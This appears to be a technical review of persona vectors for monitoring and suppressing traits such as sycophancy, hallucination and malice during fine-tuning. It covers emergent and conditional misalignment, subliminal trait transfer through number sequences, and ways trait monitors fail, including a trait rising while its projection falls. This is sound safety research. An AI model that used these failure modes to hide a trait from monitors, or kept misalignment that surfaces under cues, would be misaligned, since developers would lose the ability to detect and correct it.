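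It is best to extract the vector from the original model and keep it fixed, because a vector re-extracted at every checkpoint can change along with the trait it measures. Drake and Eberstadt instead took their vector from LoRA models that had already become misaligned. This makes the measurement partly circular for those models, as they point out, though not for the fully fine-tuned ones.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives a possible reason why neutral prompts can reveal flattery. Fine-tuning can act like adding a constant vector **b** to the residual stream. If **b** = α**v**, fine-tuning is equivalent to steering, and the shift appears on every prompt. A trait that appears only in certain situations, such as flattering users only when they present a business plan, may not produce this shift, so it is sensible to add a second set of prompts that invite the trait.

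### How well projections predict behaviour

According to *Where is the Mind?*, Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors predict and control the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning. Lambert also describes the monitoring result in words and gives no correlation, so a developer cannot tell from this account how large an error to expect.

Later work supports the general claim but shows that it depends on the trait. *Neural Transparency* had a model write system prompts that called for five levels of each trait, and found that projections rose roughly linearly with the level. The relationship was notably weak for hallucination, which the paper attributes to the complexity of the behaviour. The experiment varied the prompts given to one model, so it is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

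Drake and Eberstadt tested this more directly by studying emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They varied the rank of the LoRA adapter, which limits how complex a change the adapter can make to each weight matrix, and had a judge score answers to eight open-ended questions.

| Training on insecure code | Cosine with misalignment vector | Misaligned answers |
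|---|---:|---:|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3% |

The cosine and the behaviour fall together. LoRA training on secure code, with the same requests but safe answers, gave a cosine of about zero, so the shift along the vector came from the flaws and not from code in general. However, this result covers one broad trait in one model, and the circularity already mentioned still applies. The 7B and 14B models in the same family gave at most about 2% misaligned answers at every rank, so a trial run on a small Qwen model would have given little warning about the large one.

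### A trait hidden in number sequences

Research on subliminal learning gives stronger evidence that fine-tuning can build a steering vector into a model. In a typical experiment, a teacher model with a system prompt about loving cats writes sequences of numbers. Researchers remove any sequence with a recognisable link to cats and fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student then often names the cat as its favourite animal, although nobody could predict this from the data.

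*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a steering vector, the average difference between the teacher's activations under the cat prompt and under a neutral prompt. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how the student's activations on the training prompts had changed, also under a neutral prompt, and computed the cosine between that change and the teacher's vector. The cosine rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps. It stayed at about 0.1 in control students, which were trained on numbers written under a neutral prompt.

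They then replaced the teacher's system prompt with a steering vector. With LoRA, the cosine between this vector and the student's change was above 0.5 for every vector within 1,000 steps. With full fine-tuning, it was above 0.3 for every trait. The control value of 0.1 comes from the experiment with system prompts, so it is only a rough baseline here. That control value is still well above what random directions would give, which suggests that any training on number sequences moves the model slightly along such vectors.

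The learned direction also affected behaviour. When Blank and colleagues replaced the prompted student's activation along this direction with the original model's value, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared. A monitor could therefore detect a real change caused by training data that would pass any inspection of its content, possibly quite early in training. How early is unclear, because the study does not compare when the cosine rises with when the behaviour appears. The developer would also need a vector for the right trait in advance, and few companies monitor for traits like a love of cats.

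Students also learned random vectors, and vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang that steered the teacher only weakly. In these cases the cosine was high but the trait did not appear. Across 16 animals, students tended to acquire a preference more strongly when its vector steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct better, with a rank correlation of 0.75. An alarm therefore deserves attention only if the vector has been shown to steer the model being monitored.

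### Screening data before training

The same vector can help a developer find risky training examples before fine-tuning. Lambert describes the measure as a projection difference, which is how far a training example's activations differ from the base model's along the persona vector. A natural way to compute it is to run the training response through the model, average the activations over the response's tokens, and project the average onto the vector, then subtract the same projection for the model's own answer to the same prompt. If the training response averages (2, 1, 1) and the model's own answer averages (1, 1, 0.5), the projections are 2.2 and 1.1, and the difference is 1.1.

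Subtracting the projection of the model's own answer matters because some prompts call for warmth. A birthday message will have a high projection whoever writes it, but training on it will change the model little if the model would have written something similar. The developer can inspect the examples with the largest differences, or average the differences over the dataset to estimate which way training will shift the model. Lambert reports that this catches problems that content filters based on language models miss.

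Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the outcome without choosing a trait vector. They averaged the untrained model's activations at the last token of each training example, added a multiple of this average to the same model as it answered test questions, and observed its answers. This took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. The data looked harmless but taught Qwen3-14B to favour a particular animal, place or politician:

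| Preference | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method predicted the effect well for pandas and the UK but greatly underestimated it for Reagan. For New York, it predicted a stronger preference, but the preference almost vanished. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of coefficients and kept the best result, which a developer may be unable to do before knowing the outcome. Every example in the biased datasets carried the bias, whereas real training data would mix biased and ordinary examples. The method may help developers decide which datasets to examine, but an error like the one for New York makes it too unreliable to justify approving a dataset.

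A language model can also screen data by reading it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used one to rate how coherently and broadly a dataset pushes a model towards misbehaviour, then combined the ratings with data on how common each failure is and how prone the model already is to it. When this forecaster compared a case where a failure emerged with one where it did not, it gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. Frontier models asked directly did so 48% to 65% of the time. Removing the examples the forecaster flagged from UltraChat, a set of ordinary training conversations, usually improved results on multiple-choice questions but showed little advantage in a test of open-ended behaviour. Ratings based on the text might miss data like the number sequences, so they complement projections rather than replace them.

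Whichever method the developer chooses, the screen should use the model that will be trained, because a dataset that is safe for one model can change another, even within the same family. When Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers generated by a copy of it that favored cats, the model chose cats 67.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% before. The same numbers changed the rate by less than four percentage points in Qwen2.5 models of other sizes.

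### Setting an alarm threshold

Almost any fine-tuning moves the activations somewhat, so a non-zero projection is not enough reason to stop a run. The developer needs to know how large a shift harmless training produces. One way to find out is to fine-tune the same model several times on similar but harmless data, with the same method and number of steps, and measure the shift in each run the same way as in the real one.

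In Drake and Eberstadt's controls, for example, five LoRA runs on secure code, starting from the instruction-tuned model, gave a mean projection of 0.4 ± 1.2 on the misalignment vector. If 1.2 is a standard deviation, a threshold three standard deviations above the mean would be 4.0. The runs on insecure code gave 7.9 ± 1.2, well above that threshold.

Five runs are too few to estimate how often this threshold would raise a false alarm. If the developer simply uses the highest value from *n* harmless runs, the chance that another harmless run exceeds it is 1 in *n* + 1, or about 17% with five runs. Getting this down to 5% takes 19 runs. Checking ten checkpoints gives each run ten chances to exceed the threshold, so the developer should use each harmless run's highest value across all checkpoints, not its final value. Monitoring several traits raises the risk of false alarms further.

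In behavioural tests, *Alignment Forecasting* counts a failure as having emerged only if the increase is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. A projection monitor could use the same two conditions. The developer would compare the two checkpoints prompt by prompt to test for significance, then compare the average change with that in the harmless runs. The second condition would usually decide the result, because even a trivial shift is significant with enough prompts.

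The harmless runs have to match the real one closely. *Objective Matters* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school maths problems and tested it for traits such as narcissism. Most changes were within the margin of error after small and medium amounts of training. With more training, the amount of drift depended on the training objective and was lower for methods that penalise departures from the original model's outputs.

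The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning can even change the sign of the cosine with the misalignment vector. In Drake and Eberstadt's instruction-tuned models, full fine-tuning on secure code gave an average cosine of −0.065, and full fine-tuning on insecure code gave −0.073. A cosine of zero would be ordinary for a harmless LoRA run but unusually high for a fully fine-tuned one, so an alarm calibrated on LoRA would not flag it.

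### How a monitor fails

A general change in the model can look like a change in the trait. Drake and Eberstadt measured movement along the direction from the pretrained base model to the instruction-tuned one. All four of their fine-tuned versions of the instruction-tuned model moved back towards the base model, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80, whether they were trained on secure or insecure code. Their misalignment vector was almost at right angles to this direction, so the movement hardly affected it. A vector with a cosine of −0.3 to the same direction would show a shift of about 0.3 × 0.78 = 0.23 from the general movement alone, which is more than the +0.17 of the most misaligned model in the table.

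Subtracting the average change from the harmless runs removes much of this. In the three-number example, suppose harmless training changes the activations by (0.5, 2, 0.25). Subtracting this from (1, 2, 0.5) leaves (0.5, 0, 0.25). The projection drops from 1.1 to 0.55, but the cosine rises from 0.48 to 0.98. Half of the apparent shift towards sycophancy also occurs with harmless training, and nearly all of the remaining change is along the vector. The correction works less well if the harmless data differ in style from the real data, for example if only the real data contain many exclamation marks.

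The monitor also measures only how much a trait has changed, so a reading of zero means that the model is about as sycophantic as it was at the baseline, even if it was already very sycophantic. The choice of baseline matters when training has several stages. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that post-training can suppress a trait while leaving its direction usable, so the normal reading may differ from one stage to the next. If the developer resets the baseline after each update, small increases can each stay below the threshold but add up to a large one. Keeping the original model as a second baseline lets the developer detect the total increase.

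A monitor can miss the trait altogether if training produces it along a different direction from the one being monitored. Drake and Eberstadt extracted separate misalignment vectors from models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Before comparing the vectors, they rescaled the activations to have equal variance in every direction, because otherwise a few highly variable directions make unrelated vectors look alike. The code and medical vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other pairs had similarities between 0.03 and 0.12. Vectors from repeated training on insecure code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so chance differences between runs do not explain the low similarity between datasets. Removing the code vector from the medical model did not remove its misalignment, but removing the medical vector cut misaligned answers from about 21% to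 10%.

For these reasons, it is worth generating and scoring some responses at a few checkpoints even when the projections look normal. Mukherjee and colleagues offer some guidance on which topics to test. They trained five models, including Qwen and Llama, to be unsafe or sycophantic on one topic, then measured how often the behaviour appeared on others. They converted each rate to a normal score, on which 50% is 0 and 84% is about 1, and found that the scores for any two topics lay close to a straight line:

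Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ *a* + *b* Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a normal score, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted for each pair of topics. For sycophancy, the two rates were nearly equal, so a model that flattered users in 60% of its answers to legal questions would do so in roughly 60% of its answers about finance. A line fitted without one of the models typically explained 94% of the variance in that model's rates for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. A developer worried about flattery can therefore learn a good deal by testing only the training topic, but checking for unsafe advice requires testing other topics as well.

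## Preventative steering during fine-tuning: procedure, results and side effects

When a monitor shows sycophancy rising during fine-tuning, the developer can clean the data and start again, or finish the run and subtract the sycophancy vector whenever the model generates text. A third option is preventative steering, in which the developer adds the vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it before deployment. The resulting model is often less sycophantic than one fine-tuned on the same data without the vector.

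### Why adding a trait can reduce it

Suppose a single number describes how far the model's activations lie along the sycophancy direction. It starts at 0, and the training data contain flattering answers that the model would reproduce best at 2. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the whole shift. If the developer adds a vector that supplies 1.5 during training, the weights only have to supply the remaining 0.5. Removing the vector after training leaves the model at 0.5.

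Let *s* be the shift toward sycophancy that best fits the training data, *c* the shift the vector supplies, and *w* the shift the weights learn. If the training error is (*w* + *c* − *s*)², it is smallest when *w* = *s* − *c*. With *s* = 2 and *c* = 3, the vector supplies more sycophancy than the data contain, so the weights learn −1 to cancel the excess. Once the vector is removed, the model is less sycophantic than it was before fine-tuning. The same should happen on data with no flattery, where *s* = 0 and any positive *c* makes *w* negative.

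Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found that training changes direction in this way. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers and calculated how gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to reduce the error, would move the activations at layer 20. Without steering, the average cosine between this movement and the persona vector for malice was +0.012, so training would strengthen the trait. When they added the vector with a coefficient of 2, the average cosine was −0.021. Both numbers are small, but they are averages over many tokens, and the average along a random direction was close to zero.

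To test whether the direction of this movement matters, Grant and colleagues changed the gradient instead of adding the vector. At every layer, they forced the gradient's component along the malice vector to weaken the trait. After one pass through the malicious data, the model scored 0.5 out of 100 for malice, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. When they forced the component the other way on harmless data, the model scored 97.7. The same changes along a random direction had no effect.

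They also found the overshoot expected from the arithmetic. They took a model that had already learned to be malicious and trained it further on malicious data, with and without the vector. The model trained with the vector scored 61 points lower for malice. Preventative steering can therefore partly remove a trait the model already has, as well as block new learning.

### What the one-number model leaves out

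The one-number model predicts the direction of the effect much better than its size. In Grant and colleagues' experiment, the model before fine-tuning fitted the malicious data best with a coefficient of about 0.75. At that coefficient, fine-tuning should not shift the model along the vector, and any higher coefficient should make the fine-tuned model less malicious than the original. Yet the fine-tuned model scored 63.3 for malice with a coefficient of 1 and 33.3 with a coefficient of 2, compared with about 92 without steering. The score fell to 2.8 with a coefficient of 9.

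One reason is that a model has thousands of directions and can learn a trait through several of them. When Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's entire component along the malice vector, ordinary training still produced a malice score of 89.6, evidently by changing the weights in another way that fit the data.

After preventative steering, the model's answers had become more malicious, but its activations projected 7.0 lower on the malice vector than the original model's. The lower projection would have looked like an improvement, so a developer who uses a vector for prevention can't rely on the same vector to check the result.

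The one-number model also assumes that every training example calls for the same shift. Suppose half the examples are flattering answers about business plans, which need a shift of 2, and the rest are plain answers to other questions, which need 0. A constant vector that supplies 1 gives 1 too little for the first half and 1 too much for the second, so the weights could learn +1 for business plans and −1 for everything else. The finished model would then seem less sycophantic than the original on general questions but would still flatter users who present a business plan.

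The arithmetic also gives no reason to prefer preventative steering to steering at inference. If the weights learn the full 2 and the developer later subtracts 1.5, the model ends at the same 0.5. Any advantage has to come from effects on the model's other behavior, which a single number cannot represent.

### Setting up a run

The developer first extracts the vector from the model they plan to fine-tune and confirms that it steers that model towards the trait. Vectors that don't represent the trait usually won't work. When Grant and colleagues fine-tuned a model on malicious data, steering with a random vector of the same length left 98% of the malice in place, and steering with a sycophancy vector left 95%.

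The gradient calculation above takes little compute and can be used to check a vector before training. If the vector suits the data, adding it should turn the cosine from positive to negative. Grant and colleagues found that adding a malice vector flipped the cosine along both the malice and sycophancy directions, whereas adding a sycophancy vector flipped it only along the sycophancy direction. The training results were consistent with this. With a coefficient of 5, the malice vector reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, but the sycophancy vector reduced malice only from 91.7 to 81.4. The check can also overestimate how well a vector will work. On the same model, a hallucination vector shifted the gradient strongly but lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

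Next, the developer chooses where to add the vector. The simplest option is a single layer, usually the one where the vector steers best. The alternative is to steer at every layer, using each layer's own vector. In both cases, the code applies the usual steering formula to every token of every training example, including prompt tokens.

The coefficient needs to be tuned again, because the best value now also depends on the number of layers and on how strongly the data show the trait. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tried coefficients of 1 and 5 at a single layer and kept 5, which worked better. Tuning only to reduce the unwanted trait will tend to favour a coefficient that is too high, since enough steering can also stop the model from learning what it should from the data.

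Grant and colleagues measured how much preventative steering also suppresses learning that the developer wants. They rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters and treated the capitals as a harmless habit that the model was supposed to learn. After training without steering, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals. Steering with a coefficient of 2 lowered the malice score from 91.9 to 37.5, but it also lowered the share of capitals to 50.8%. With coefficients of 3 or more, the malice almost disappeared, but the model no longer learned to write in capitals. A developer with customer-service data could similarly test whether the model still learns something the data should teach, such as the company's returns policy.

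After training, the developer removes the vector and keeps the new weights. All tests must come after this step, because the model shows the trait far more strongly with the vector in place than without it. Running the finished model requires no access to its activations and no extra computing time.

The evaluation should include the original model and a version fine-tuned without steering, since a trait score of 30 means little alone. Riché and colleagues use these two models to calculate how much of the increase a method prevents:

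suppression = (plain fine-tuning − steered) / (plain fine-tuning − original)

For example, if plain fine-tuning raises sycophancy from 10 to 90 and the steered model scores 30, steering prevented 60 of the 80 points of increase, so the suppression is 75%. A value above 100% means that steering reduced the trait below its level before fine-tuning. The developer should report this number alongside a measure of how well the model learned the intended task.

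### Learning facts without learning to guess

Two of the researchers who introduced persona vectors tested preventative steering on a seemingly harmless task, teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training data ended. Training on new facts can encourage hallucination because a model has little basis for distinguishing a true statement it has never encountered from an invented one. It may therefore learn to state things it has no basis for instead of learning the facts.

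The researchers turned each fact into 20 question-and-answer conversations and fine-tuned the model on them, with and without preventative steering at all layers. For comparison, they took the model fine-tuned without steering and subtracted the hallucination vector at inference. For each method, they then looked for the coefficient that returned hallucination to its original level, a score of about 20 out of 100.

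| | Coefficient | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | – | about 6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | – | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |
| Inference-time steering | 2.0 | 37% |

Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy by 87 points. Preventative steering kept 84% of that gain, and inference-time steering kept 36%. Inference-time steering also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while preventative steering preserved it. This comparison is the best evidence for preferring preventative steering, because the level of hallucination was the same under both methods.

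The experiment doesn't show whether the model forgot the facts it fails to give. Steering a model away from hallucination may make it reluctant to give answers it has learned, which lowers its accuracy score just as forgetting would. If reluctance explains much of the drop to 37%, inference-time steering damages the model's knowledge less than the table suggests, though a user who asks for those facts still won't get them.

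Preventative steering does not always reduce accuracy. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that on FoQA, a set of questions in Faroese, it raised the share of exactly correct answers from 40.7% without steering to 48.9% with a coefficient of 5, averaged over five runs. The improvement grew with each increase in the coefficient. The paper suggests that the vector may prevent overfitting but does not establish the cause, and the effect could be specific to this setup.

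A developer may not know whether a dataset will cause a trait and may want to steer just in case. The paper that reports the facts experiment therefore also tests steering during training on correct medical answers and on the model's own answers. Without steering, neither dataset made the model more malicious, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. With steering, malice stayed at about zero, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from their ordinary levels to about zero. MMLU accuracy barely changed.

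This is what the one-number model predicts when *s* = 0, so preventative steering changes a model even when there is nothing to prevent. A drop in sycophancy may be welcome, but the model might also have become less likely to agree with users who are right, which MMLU would not detect.

### Effects on refusal

A stable MMLU score is weak evidence that steering has had no side effects. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three small chat models at inference and measured how much their other behaviours changed. Reasoning scores typically changed by less than 2%, but social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to prolong a conversation, changed by about 5% on two of the models and over 10% on Llama-3.1-8B. In one setting, steering Llama away from hallucination made it more willing to answer harmful requests.

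In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether preventative steering has similar effects. They fine-tuned three chat models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while adding the vector for that trait at one layer. At each of 13 coefficients from 0 to 3, they measured the trait, coherence, and scores on MMLU and three benchmarks of harmful requests. HarmBench measures the share of harmful requests that succeed, and StrongREJECT grades the harmful answers against a rubric. They used XSTest to measure the share of unsafe prompts that the model complies with.

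| Trait in data and vector | Model | HarmBench success, coefficient 0 | HarmBench success, coefficient 3 | Trait score, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
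| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

Fine-tuning without steering raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The hallucination vector reduced hallucination only partly, but it made the models refuse far more harmful requests. Most of the increase in refusals came by a coefficient of 1.25, when hallucination was still above 96% on all three models. A developer who measured only hallucination at that coefficient would have concluded that the vector did almost nothing.

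Steering may have increased refusals partly by preventing fine-tuning from weakening them. Without steering, the models fine-tuned on hallucinated answers complied with many more harmful requests than those fine-tuned on sycophantic answers, so the hallucination data seem to have weakened refusal. If the vector kept the models from learning some of the effects of the data, it could have prevented this one too. Tang and colleagues suggest this explanation. They report no HarmBench scores for the original chat models, so it is unclear whether steering returned refusal to its original level or raised it above that.

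The choice of measures may make the change look better than it is. All three benchmarks, as used here, improve when a model refuses more, and none of the results cover refusal of harmless requests, so a model that refused half of those would still score very well. The hallucination vector might cause such refusals, since a tendency not to answer when uncertain could extend to other kinds of requests. The stable MMLU scores make a general refusal to answer unlikely, but the model could still be too cautious about requests that only sound dangerous.

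Even the safety benchmarks gave conflicting results. On the two Qwen models, hallucination steering brought HarmBench and StrongREJECT close to zero, but XSTest levelled off at roughly 25–30% compliance on the 7B model and 37–43% on the 14B model. With sycophancy steering, the benchmarks moved in opposite directions on every model. For Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench ended at its starting value, StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. On Llama, HarmBench success rose while XSTest compliance fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%.

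Each of these numbers comes from a single training run, without a confidence interval. The hallucination results are large enough, and similar enough across the three models, that they probably aren't due to chance. But another run might reverse Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9% under sycophancy steering. Tang and colleagues chose the layers for the 14B model by scaling up from the 7B model instead of testing them, so a different layer might have suppressed the trait more.

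Their study doesn't show whether preventative or inference-time steering is safer. They applied inference-time steering to the original chat models, whose trait scores were between 4% and 34%, and did not run the safety benchmarks on those steered models. For a fair comparison, they would have had to steer the fine-tuned model at inference until it matched the preventatively steered one, as in the facts experiment.

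### Why hallucination fell in one experiment and not the other

In the facts experiment, preventative steering with a coefficient of 1.25 returned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to its original level of hallucination. In Tang and colleagues' audit, the same model still scored 77.3% with a coefficient of 3. The two experiments differ in where the vector was added and in the training data.

The facts experiment steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered only layer 16. The effects of steering successive layers can add up, so a coefficient of 1.25 at every layer may be a much larger intervention than a coefficient of 3 at one layer. A model steered at a single layer can also learn the trait in later layers. Grant and colleagues also steered one layer of this model during training on hallucinated answers, and the score stayed at 86.0, which is consistent with single-layer steering being less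 effective.

The training data probably also matter. The new facts were true, and any hallucination was a side effect of learning them. Tang and colleagues used answers that contained hallucinations, so every example trained the model directly on the trait. In the one-number model, fitting the facts might require a shift of 0.5 and fitting the hallucinated answers a shift of 2, in which case the same vector would be enough for the facts but not for the hallucinated answers.

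Nobody has separated these two explanations by changing the layers and the data one at a time. The obvious next experiment is to steer all layers during training on Tang and colleagues' data. A higher coefficient at one layer is also worth trying, because the audit stopped at 3 and malice kept falling well beyond that in Grant and colleagues' runs. Both changes also increase the risk of interfering with whatever else the data should teach.

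Steering at a single layer is sometimes enough. In the audit, it reduced sycophancy to 27.9% on Llama, but only to 59.8% on Qwen2.5-7B and 76.4% on Qwen2.5-14B. Grant and colleagues found that it worked less well for malice on Llama, with a score of 55.8 after steering. These are all ordinary chat models of similar size, so a developer has little reason to expect the coefficient, or even the degree of success, to carry over from one to another.

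### Using a prompt instead of a vector

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea without directly modifying activations. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, such as flattering the user, and leaves it out when the model is in use. Because the instruction already accounts for the flattery in the training answers, the model is less likely to learn to flatter users in general. The method works on any model that a developer can fine-tune, including closed models that outsiders can train only through a company's interface.

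Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate the method by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, from which it learned both habits. When they told the model in the training prompts that it always speaks Spanish, after training it answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals. Telling it that it always uses capitals suppressed the capitals instead of the Spanish. A single instruction describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including one of insecure code. The models still learned the narrow task of writing insecure code.

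The instruction has to describe the trait. Tan and colleagues tested a placebo worded much like one of their successful prompts but without the mention of errors in the code, and it did not prevent misalignment. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the best instructions were generally those that produced the most unwanted behaviour before training. Across four experiments, the correlation between how much of the behaviour an instruction produced and how well it worked was 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, the first measure could not predict the second because the base model did not follow the instructions at all.

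Small changes in the wording of an inoculation prompt can matter a great deal. In a test of sycophancy in maths, Wichers and colleagues found that telling a model during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked well, but "respond as if" lost most of the benefit. On clean data, inoculation did not significantly harm performance on the trained tasks, although in one case the model became worse at following instructions.

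In Grant and colleagues' direct comparison, inoculation prompting and preventative steering prevented about the same amount of malice in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when matched for how much they reduced the capitals. Inoculation prompts made the malicious answers easier for the model to predict, whereas the vector made them harder to predict at the coefficients that worked. The prompts also brought the gradient along the malice vector close to zero, while the vector reversed it. That probably explains why prompts removed little malice from models that already had it. Among models with a moderate level of malice, a single fixed prompt lowered the score from 34.3 by about 9 points, while the vector lowered it to 2.1.

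Neither preventative steering nor inoculation prompting is better for every model and trait. On Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation reduced malice to 0.9, while steering left it at 55.8 in the same comparison. On Qwen3-4B, inoculation lowered hallucination from 99.2 to 56.3, and steering hardly changed it. Steering has an advantage when prompting doesn't elicit the trait. Riché and colleagues trained models on hate speech, which safety training had taught them to refuse, and on a letter cipher they had never learned. Inoculation prompts failed to suppress either, but preventative steering did well on both. Steering failed when they trained a base model on sycophantic data, as did every earlier method they tried.

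Riché and colleagues' own method replaces the vector with a LoRA adapter. They train the adapter to produce the unwanted trait, freeze it while training a second adapter on the task, then discard the first. On average across nine combinations of model and task, this balanced suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the desired one better than steering or prompting did, but the confidence intervals were too wide to establish by how much.

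Inoculation prompting has also been tested in a frontier company's production reinforcement learning. According to Riché and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 a 75–90% reduction in the misalignment that follows from learning to cheat on tasks. The preventative steering experiments described above used supervised fine-tuning of open models.

### When the trait returns under a cue

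After one of these treatments, a model may pass the usual tests because the unwanted trait is gone, or because it now appears only in particular circumstances. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that the second outcome is common. The paper defines conditional misalignment as harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt shares some feature with the training data, and that goes beyond the harmful behaviour in that data.

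The researchers first tried diluting harmful data with harmless data. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this mix gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. When they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip into one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

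The effect was larger with insecure code. After training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o seemed almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions, but a system prompt asking for answers as a Python string raised the rate of misaligned answers to 22.3%. Such a cue could still bring back misalignment when the model was trained on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour.

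Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. On three datasets, Dubiński and colleagues found that it prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but that system prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back, even when they had the opposite meaning. Riché and colleagues confirmed this on Qwen models. For example, an instruction not to give dangerous sports advice could make an inoculated model misbehave. Training on answers the model had produced itself, or on answers with written reasoning, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

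Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied which prompts bring the trait back. They inoculated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against five kinds of bad advice. The resulting models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the malicious-assistant prompt from training. That increase is not very surprising, since the prompt asks for malice, but less direct prompts, such as one about unusual tips, also raised the rate.

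A prompt's similarity in wording to the inoculation prompt only moderately predicted its effect. Kwon and colleagues predicted the effect better by comparing the model's activations just before it answered with its average activations on the inoculated training examples. On the 7B model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misalignment, compared with 0.67 for similarity of wording. On the 14B model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51. Developers can use this method to find risky prompts that no one would pick out by reading them, though the study doesn't show that the similar activations cause the misbehaviour.

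There is much less evidence for preventative steering. Dubiński and colleagues did not test it. Riché and colleagues did, in an extended version of their search for prompts that bring a trait back, and they report conclusions similar to those of their main comparison. That comparison covers inoculation prompts and adapters, so the reported similarity doesn't establish how often a trait returns after preventative steering. Grant and colleagues found that most of a steered model's remaining malice disappeared when they tested it under a different system prompt from the one used in training. The remaining malice was therefore partly tied to the training context, which is a mild form of the same problem.

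Preventative steering may be safer in this respect, because users can't add a vector to the activations, whereas after inoculation they can type something close to the training prompt. But a prompt can still move the activations in much the same direction. The instructions used to produce the persona vector do this, and Kwon and colleagues' result suggests that quite different instructions might too. The business-plan example is another reason for caution, because a constant vector could leave a trait in place in situations where the data showed it most.

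A developer can test for this by giving the fine-tuned model prompts that resemble the training data, the instructions used for extraction, and the negations of those instructions. The original model should get the same prompts, since almost any chat model will flatter somewhat when told to. Only flattery beyond the original model's would suggest that fine-tuning left a trait that appears when cued.

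## Using one vector across the training stages of a single model

A developer who wants to know how each stage of post-training changed an assistant's sycophancy needs one fixed vector, as when monitoring fine-tuning, that still works on the later models. Within a single model's history it probably will, because each stage starts from the previous stage's weights.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish its intermediate checkpoints. They tried to extract vectors for malice, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from each of 17 pretraining checkpoints, but failed at the first two. They then added each extracted vector to the final base model and to the versions produced by SFT, DPO and RLVR.

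### Extracting a vector from a base model

The usual extraction starts with a system prompt, but a base model only continues text and has not been trained to follow one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore replaced the system prompt with a description of a man called Alex, and each question with the beginning of a sentence about him. For malice, Alex has a cold intent to cause harm in one description and a strong ethical compass in the opposite one. The model then continues a line such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside".

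For sycophancy, one version of Alex drops any opinion as soon as he senses disagreement, while the other gives honest feedback. In a typical opening, a friend with a new business idea asks Alex whether it is as brilliant as the friend believes. A judge scores the continuations for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers compute the difference of means as before. They cut each continuation off at 64 tokens because a base model doesn't reliably stop on its own.

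A vector from this procedure represents how the model writes about a malicious or flattering man, while an assistant speaks in the first person in a chat format. When a base model's vector is applied to an assistant, both the type of text and the training differ, so either could explain a weak result.

### Scaling the vector to the target model

The size of OLMo-3's activations varies widely over pretraining, especially near the start, so the same push could be violent at one checkpoint and negligible at another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues correct for this by scaling the vector to the model they are steering:

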